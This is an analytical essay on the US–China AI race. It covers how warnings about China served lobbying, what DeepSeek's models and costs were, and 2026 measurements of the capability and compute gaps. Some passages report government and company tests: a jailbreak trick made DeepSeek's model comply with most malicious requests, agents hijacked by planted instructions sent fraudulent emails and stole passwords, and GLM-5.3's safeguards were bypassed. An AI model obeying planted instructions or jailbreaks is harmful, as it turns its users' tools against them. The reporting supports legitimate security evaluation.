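In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The next year Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, appearing before the Senate over the misuse of his users' data, argued that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if Congress restricted technologies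 such as facial recognition.

Military contractors made a similar argument for spending more on defence. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer does not say what kind of spending he meant. Among companies, American funding was larger. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Wang might have been right about some part of military spending, but listeners could not have checked his claim without knowing which part. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir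 won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

The most influential official warning came from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many of its members came from the technology industry. In its final report in 2021, the commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It mainly claimed that the United States was badly prepared for what was coming, which is harder to test than a claim that China was already ahead. It recommended more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

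Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, went much further that October. He told the Financial Times that China had already won and that the United States would have no chance of competing in 15 to 20 years. He blamed slow bureaucracy, Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon and long debates about the ethics of AI. Chaillan knew the Pentagon's software problems at first hand, but those problems did not show how good Chinese AI was. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies spent the following year trying to match it.

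### Chip controls and a proposed Manhattan Project

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These export controls relied on a US advantage, because the American company Nvidia designed the best chips for training AI and China could not yet make comparable ones.

Several of the people behind the controls had worked on the question for years. Jason Matheny had studied risks of human extinction at Oxford and served on Schmidt's commission. He, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, or at the White House science office. None of them was selling a product to the Pentagon, which complicates the idea that Silicon Valley invented the race for profit. Many officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly,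 and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage over all others. If they were right, even a lead of a few months would matter enormously.

In *Competing with China for the Century*, Michael Brown (2023) told the House committee on competition with China that the United States had already had "many Sputnik moments" and had failed to respond to any of them. Brown had run the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and was by then a partner at Shield Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in such technology. His examples included a spy balloon, a hypersonic missile test, stolen government personnel files and a supercomputer that had since lost its place as the world's fastest, but no AI models. He also cited an Australian study that put China ahead in 37 of 44 important technologies, though the study ranked countries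 by their influential research papers, not by working products.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme to reach AGI before China, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the commission's members. One member, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

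Chinese policy shows little evidence of the race for AGI that the proposal assumed. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its fullest national AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The Chinese government also has not brought the country's compute under central control, as a state crash programme would probably require. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, and a state could keep such a programme secret, as the United States did in the 1940s. But Altman had told officials in 2017 that China's AGI project was already under way, and seven years later there was still little public sign of it.

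### A coalition with different aims

By the end of 2024 both parties supported doing more to stay ahead of China in AI, but they and their allies in industry favoured different measures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted tighter export controls. In an essay that year he proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the necessary chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar expansion of data centres and power plants to beat China. He then started an investment fund that buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies, and it grew to more than $1.5 billion.

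The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which wanted less regulation, paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Facebook's owner, Meta, ran advertisements warning that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to protect its competitive edge. The group's chief executive argued separately that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to pull ahead.

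Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Stewart McClure used Sputnik the same way in 1957 to revive an education bill.

In the 1980s, computer makers eventually challenged the minimum prices that American chip makers had won against Japan, because they had to pay those prices. Nvidia had a comparable reason to resist controls on its exports, which it called "misguided". It did not dispute that there was a race, but argued that America would win by selling its chips to the world. Companies with large sums at stake therefore contested the remedy much more than the claim about China.

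Transformer gives good evidence of who benefited from the warnings, but weaker evidence of how much the lobbying changed policy, since officials who sincerely feared China would have supported many of the same measures without being lobbied.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund. In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose model. On 20 January 2025 it published R1, which it had built from V3 to solve harder problems.

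V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 per cent, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In this design, called "mixture of experts", the model contains many smaller networks and activates only a few for each token. This makes each answer cheaper to produce and reduces the computing needed for training.

R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long series of steps before giving an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made it. Its engineers first used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 they therefore began by training on a few thousand examples of clear, conversational reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning, selected good answers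 from the resulting model and trained on these along with other kinds of writing. A final round of reinforcement learning aimed to make R1 more helpful and less harmful.

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that on published tests R1 was about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1, and V3 equalled OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so by these tests DeepSeek was about four months behind in reasoning. GPT-4o had come out in May 2024 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, which put V3 six or seven months behind in general ability. OpenAI had also announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, a month before R1 appeared, but had not yet released it.

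R1 was therefore close to the best American models but not ahead of them. It was unusual in being both good and open. Anyone could download its weights under a licence that allowed almost any use, whereas o1 was available only through OpenAI. DeepSeek charged developers about 4 per cent of what OpenAI charged for o1, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. That figure compares prices, not costs, and OpenAI's price may have included a large profit.

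### What the $5.6 million paid for

The most widely repeated fact about DeepSeek was that its model cost less than $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers the final training of V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The dollar amounts for each stage in the table below are calculated the same way.

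| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training of V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extra training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training after that, to improve its answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total for V3 | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that the company first published a cost for turning V3 into R1 in September 2025, in a *Nature* paper that gave the figure as $294,000, using 512 chips. Adding this to the figure for V3 gives about $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" was roughly right for the final training of both models.

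*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also supports the V3 figure. It used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size should take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It concluded that V3 followed the usual relationship between a model's size and the computing needed to train it.

But the report said that the total left out earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek used to choose its design and data. Since the figure is a number of chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an American open model, objects to single dollar figures like DeepSeek's because such omissions can be large. To choose one setting, which controls how quickly the model learns, its developers tried four values, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours.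 That took almost 37,000 chip-hours, or about $74,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price.

Many people compared the DeepSeek figure with much broader spending. New America's *DeepSeek's Disruption*, for example, compared the cost of "just under $6 million" with the hundreds of millions that American firms were putting into AI infrastructure. That spending also paid for data centres that would train later models and serve millions of customers. The missile gap had rested on a similar mismatch between American plans and Soviet capacity. New America also made a fairer comparison, between the roughly 2,000 chips DeepSeek used to train its model and the 16,000 Meta needed for its latest one, but this left out how long each company ran them.

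DeepSeek had made a real advance in efficiency. But the $5.6 million figure for V3's training run did not measure how much a rival would have to spend before it could train a similar model for that amount.

### The chips and the stock market

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 for Chinese customers after the October 2022 US export controls, with slower connections between chips to stay within their limits. A year later the Biden administration tightened the rules and stopped its sale to China.

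R1's success therefore gave little evidence about the stricter controls, because DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before they took effect. It did show that the first version of the controls had left Chinese companies with chips good enough to train a strong model. As Rhodium Group pointed out, it did not show that large amounts of compute no longer mattered. DeepSeek had published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too.

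On Monday 27 January 2025, investors sold technology shares because they feared that efficient models would reduce demand for expensive chips. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a record for one company in one day, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese social media boosts DeepSeek AI launch*. DeepSeek's V3 report had been public for a month by then, and R1 for a week. The company's free app had also reached the top of Apple's download chart, which probably did more to bring the news to investors than any technical report.

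The research firm Graphika found that Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media had praised DeepSeek online in the days before US stocks fell. Business Recorder's *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout* reports that they promoted the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance. The timing does not show that these posts caused the fall, and American investors and journalists were also discussing DeepSeek at length. Khrushchev had boasted about Soviet missiles for similar reasons, but anyone could download DeepSeek's model and test it, which was not possible with the missiles in 1959.

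### "AI's Sputnik moment"

Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz and an ally of Trump, wrote on X that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (quoted in Steidler, *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*). His firm invested in AI companies and had just spent money to defeat a state law on AI safety.

The phrase reached the Senate within a day or so. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader there, had spent the previous two years trying to pass AI laws with Republican support. On 27 January, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer (2025) noted that people were calling the news a Sputnik moment and warned that "if Congress does not lead the way, we are going to fall behind". The next day, in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said it was all but official that "China is catching up with the U.S. on AI". He added that if the U.S. fell behind in AI it would fall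 behind "everywhere", and that nothing would compare with China reaching AGI first.

Trump called DeepSeek "a wakeup call for our industries", but also called its achievement a "positive". Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, thought the United States was "on the right track", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a congressional hearing that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up. Ten months earlier he had told another committee that the United States was lucky not to have to worry about such a surprise. Some commentators immediately rejected the comparison with Sputnik, for example in The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment*.

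Schumer was right that China was catching up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Schumer also predicted that falling behind in AI would mean falling behind everywhere, but he offered no evidence for the steps in between. His prediction resembled the Defense Science Board's chain of reasoning from memory chips to military superiority.

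DeepSeek's R1 resembled Sputnik more in the surprise it caused than in what it achieved. The Soviet Union had put a satellite into orbit before anyone else, while DeepSeek had matched, at a lower cost, something an American company had released months earlier. Outsiders could also examine R1 much more closely than a Soviet rocket, because DeepSeek published the weights and submitted its methods to scientific review for Nature. One of the reviewers, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand". But outsiders could not learn from the weights how many chips DeepSeek owned or how much it had spent on failed experiments, and much of the argument in Washington was about those two questions.

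### What the government's tests found

The US government later ran its own tests of DeepSeek's models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 CAISI compared R1, an update of R1 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

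NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model also performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less on average, so DeepSeek's products were no longer clearly the cheapest at their level of performance.

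The results on security were worse for DeepSeek. When the testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers also planted hostile instructions in the work of software agents. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow them. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

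Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But the evaluation did not test R1 against the models of January 2025. One of the American models it tested, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The tests showed who was ahead that September, but they did not contradict the earlier finding that R1 had equalled o1. Lutnick also had an interest in the result, since his department was promoting American AI abroad. The evaluation also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

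CAISI's (2026) test of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed how much such comparisons depend on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as good as American models released two months before. On CAISI's set, which included tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its eight-month figure more trustworthy than the two months suggested by DeepSeek's. V4 scored 97 per cent on one mathematics competition test, where OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 100, but 44 per cent on CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs from one computer language to another, where GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI also found, less conveniently for Lutnick, that V4 cost less to use than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks.

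### How two countries read the same model

In November 2026 Liu and Widder published a comparison of how Americans and Chinese had interpreted DeepSeek. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) summarises their study, *AI is Discursive, AI is Material*, which used texts from the months after R1's release. For official views they used US government documents and Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency. For the views of people interested in technology they used Reddit, an American discussion site, and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

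The researchers then compared how each group wrote about national sovereignty, the scale of computing, and openness. Each subject has a physical side, such as a chip, a data centre or a file of model weights, so they could ask what different people thought the same object proved.

The groups differed most clearly over the Nvidia chips.

| Source | What the chip meant |
|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that was leaking |
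| Xinhuanet | A blockade that had failed |
| Reddit | A reason for Nvidia's share price to move |
| Zhihu | A sign that China still depended on Nvidia |

In a report, the House committee on competition with China accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold back Chinese AI. It also called R1 an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. That was also a gap claim, and less accurate than Schumer's. Engineers on Zhihu were more sober, cheering DeepSeek but pointing out that it still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running AI on its chips.

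Liu and Widder found that neither the American nor the Chinese government gave up on huge data centres after DeepSeek released R1, though the model might have persuaded them that such centres were unnecessary. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build quickly.

The researchers describe a cycle in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then treat the results as proof of the race. Export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and officials cited that success as a reason for more controls. This resembles the circular reasoning Kaufmann found in the case for invading Iraq, though a policy can also need tightening because it has a real gap.

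The study is good evidence that people fitted R1 into beliefs they already held. It is harder to treat its four sources as the views of two nations, because Reddit and Zhihu attract particular kinds of users, many Reddit users live outside the US, and a state news site serves a different purpose from a congressional report. The researchers also go beyond their comparison when they conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Commentary can show how people interpreted R1, but test scores are better evidence of whether Chinese models were catching up, and the scores showed that they were.

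### What the alarm justified

In 2025 politicians and companies used alarm about Chinese AI to support faster building, tighter chip controls and lighter regulation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for speeding up data-centre projects and removing regulatory barriers, and said the country must win "just like we won the space race", according to The Hill. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, and his adviser David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that the decision was right. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law. About five months after R1, members of both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China spoke of "a new Cold War", Newsday reported.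 Competition with China was used to argue both for and against chip exports. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 to China, which fitted Sacks's view that Chinese AI should run on American chips. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*, Schumer attacked the sale for helping China win the AI race.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that the case for lighter regulation is self-defeating. If rivals learn each other's methods so quickly that a lead disappears within months, he writes, then it is a mistake to give up safety rules to gain a few months. R1 is a good example of how quickly methods spread. His argument is weaker against people who think that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first will stay ahead for good, because in that case a few months could be decisive.

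By November 2026 the official warning had shifted from China's possible future inventions to Americans' current use of Chinese AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were in wide use across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. It said the United States had no open-weight competitor at that price and performance. It also attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models, partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

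Both findings could be true. A model can draw heavily on American ones and still be good enough to replace them, and a company choosing software may not care where its abilities came from. The committee compared the danger to that of Huawei and ZTE equipment. Small American telephone companies bought it because it was affordable and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. In 1987 the Defense Science Board had feared a similar dependence on Japanese chips, but that was mostly a forecast. The committee was describing purchases and downloads that had already happened, although it found much of this use hard to track.

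## What measurements of the US–China AI gap show in 2026

In early December 2026, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best American model on sale, according to one set of general tests. Tests of hacking ability mostly showed a lag of four to seven months. The gap in computing power was much wider. One of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. These figures measure different things, so they can all be right.

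### How to calculate a lag in months

A lag in months is the time between one side reaching a level of performance and the other side reaching it. Suppose an American model scores 60 on a test in March. In September, its successor scores 72 and a Chinese model reaches 60. The Chinese side is then six months behind in reaching 60 and 12 points behind the best American model. These scores are invented, as are the two possible continuations in the table below.

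| Date | Chinese score | Best American score | When an American model first reached the Chinese score | Lag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60 | 72 | March | 6 months | 12 points |
| December, if American progress speeds up | 72 | 90 | September | 3 months | 18 points |
| The following August, if American progress stops | 71 | 72 | September | 11 months | 1 point |

If American progress speeds up, the lag in months halves while the difference in score grows by half. If American progress stops, the Chinese model comes within a point of the American one, but 11 months late. Someone who wants the race to look close can therefore quote whichever measure makes the gap look smaller.

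### General tests of the best models

In the most recent calculation, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a closed model (one that a company offers only through its own services) had an equal or higher score.

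The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. On that date, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points to Kimi's 337.

The lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Counting from that day would make the lag at release 52 days.

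K3.1 Pro also shows how quickly a gap in points can change. On a separate Artificial Analysis index, it scored 55 at launch, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and three below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models explain at least part of the wider gap, but Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from time to time.

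K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, had caused more alarm. Moonshot released it in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States to weeks, but Raschka's method gives a gap of 95 days.

The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3 had cut the lag from over a year to about four months. Four months is close to Raschka's figure, but "over a year" is hard to reconcile with earlier measurements. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps its own index of model ability, found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average. It put the average at four months for January to May 2026. K3 therefore maintained a lag that was already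 short.

A single release can change the measured gap a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis scores, finds that the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses other tests, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1. These findings can both be true because R1 was much better at reasoning than V3. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, less than half of V3's 9.8 months.

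Nearly all these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are a reasonable guide to the gap between China and the United States only because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. Some of the lag may come from openness rather than nationality. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December, further behind than K3.1 Pro.

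### Government tests

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a longer lag than Raschka did. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released on 16 June by the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at the time, but that its overall ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

CAISI combined its test results by estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. For example, if the weaker model solves a task half the time (odds of one to one), the stronger model has odds of ten to one and solves it about 91 per cent of the time.

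As with DeepSeek V4, the size of the American lead depended heavily on the test. The table below gives scores in per cent. Each American score is the highest among the three American models CAISI tested.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language | 42 | 80 | 38 |
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21 | 57 | 36 |
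| Fixing reported faults in real software | 75 | 90 | 14 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 96 | 4 |
| School mathematics competition | 99 | 100 | 1 |

The small differences in mathematics and science mean little, because a test cannot distinguish between models that get almost everything right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

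CAISI's department promotes American AI, so the fairness of its methods matters. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used the prompt Z.ai recommends; scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI also reproduced some of the company's published results. It switched off the American models' outer safety filters because refusals would have hidden how capable the models were. That was sensible for comparing ability, but ordinary customers could not get all of the American performance that CAISI measured.

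Governments have paid particular attention to hacking. CAISI and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 within days of its release. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) required a model to turn a known flaw into a complete attack. K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The agencies did not name the American models, so readers cannot convert the difference into a lead in months.

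Other hacking tests do show a lag. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared how well the two models attacked three simulated computer networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

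| Measurement in 2026 | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
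| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

A lag does not measure how much harm the trailing model could do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of the group's research, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. For people who defend computer networks, this matters more than whether an American model could have done the same in spring.

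Anthropic made a similar point about GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to selected users. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the simulated tests. Anthropic had reasons to stress the danger, since it competes with Z.ai and wants tighter export controls, but CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

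### What the tests miss

All these lags are between models that companies have released or allowed outsiders to test. As Raschka points out, American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company finishes a model two months before selling it, while a Chinese company publishes its model at once, a public lag of three months means a real lag of five. Companies do sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. Chinese companies can do the same, so the true lag could also be shorter than the public one.

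Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight whose questions are private. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models more than those of closed models, though the private tests may also cover harder skills.

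GLM-5.2's results support that suspicion. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on CAISI's own software test, which Z.ai could not have prepared the model for, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Moonshot likewise published results that showed K3.1 Pro about level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In January, however, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that leading figures in the industry were playing down hopes of catching up. Companies gain from claiming to be level with the Americans when they are selling a model, and from admitting that they are behind when they are asking their government for chips or money, so neither kind of statement can replace an outside test.

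Even a good test covers only part of what people pay AI models to do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that companies with closed models may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that gives away its weights sees much less of what its users do, because many of them run the model on their own machines. Tests with fixed questions could miss this advantage.

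### Chips and data centres

The largest measured American lead is in compute. Analysts usually convert different chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, by dividing each chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). By this measure, the Huawei Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia had the capacity of about 81,000 H100s in August 2026 (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*).

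Epoch AI's November 2026 article *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* put the Horinger data centre's capacity at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. This implies Colossus 2 had the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s.

The analysts used satellite pictures to see which buildings at Horinger were complete and whether the fans on their cooling towers were turning. They combined this with company statements and estimates of the chips available. American intelligence agencies were most accurate about Soviet missiles when they used a similar method, counting launchers under construction.

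The site's recent growth shows why such counts are useful. Horinger's capacity rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. If it grew by the same factor over the next 14 months, it would reach about 345,000 in October 2027. But in August the analysts could see only one building under construction and another nearly ready to open, so they projected 141,000 for early 2028.

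But Horinger is only one site. A Chinese company could train models at several sites, rent chips in another country or use smuggled ones. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers. The H100 measure also leaves out how fast chips exchange data and how well their software works.

The gap in new chips is even wider. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will rise from nearly 3 times to 9 times over that period.

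Multiplying these ratios puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at a little over 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028, when Huawei would still produce only about 1 per cent as much as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, giving it eleven times as much in all, it could reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar result using a different method. It calculated that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. But it calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than Chinese factories could make before 2028 or 2029. Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, so American policy could narrow this gap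 faster than Huawei could.

Chinese companies also have trouble using Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI describes the software for these chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. But domestic chips already run some popular open-weight models and are starting to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

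### Why the lag is so short

China has so few advanced chips that it should be years behind the United States if compute alone determined progress. American companies and officials often attribute the short lag to distillation, in which a company puts thousands of hard questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The company then avoids some of the many experiments it would otherwise need to find out which examples and methods work.

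Distillation would produce the pattern in the tests, where Chinese models reach each level a few months after American ones. It would also make it hard for Chinese companies to take the lead, because they would need a better model to learn from. If distillation explains the short lag, then the lag depends partly on continued American progress and is weaker evidence of what Chinese companies could do alone.

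Events in the second half of 2026 provided some evidence on whether Chinese models depend on distilling American ones. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to stop it. Chinese companies then released no major new flagship model for more than two months. She Zongming writes that many people took this pause as proof that Chinese models depended on copying. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, he called it the clearest counterexample. Moonshot had already attributed K3's progress to original changes in the model's design.

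Neither the pause in flagship releases nor the arrival of K3.1 Pro settles the matter. Companies often go a few months without releasing a flagship model, and Chinese developers were releasing smaller, cheaper ones in the meantime. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, K3.1 Pro was K3 with further training. It could therefore still have benefited from anything K3 learned before the defences went up. A better test would be whether Chinese companies keep the same lag with a model they train from scratch after losing easy access to American models' answers.

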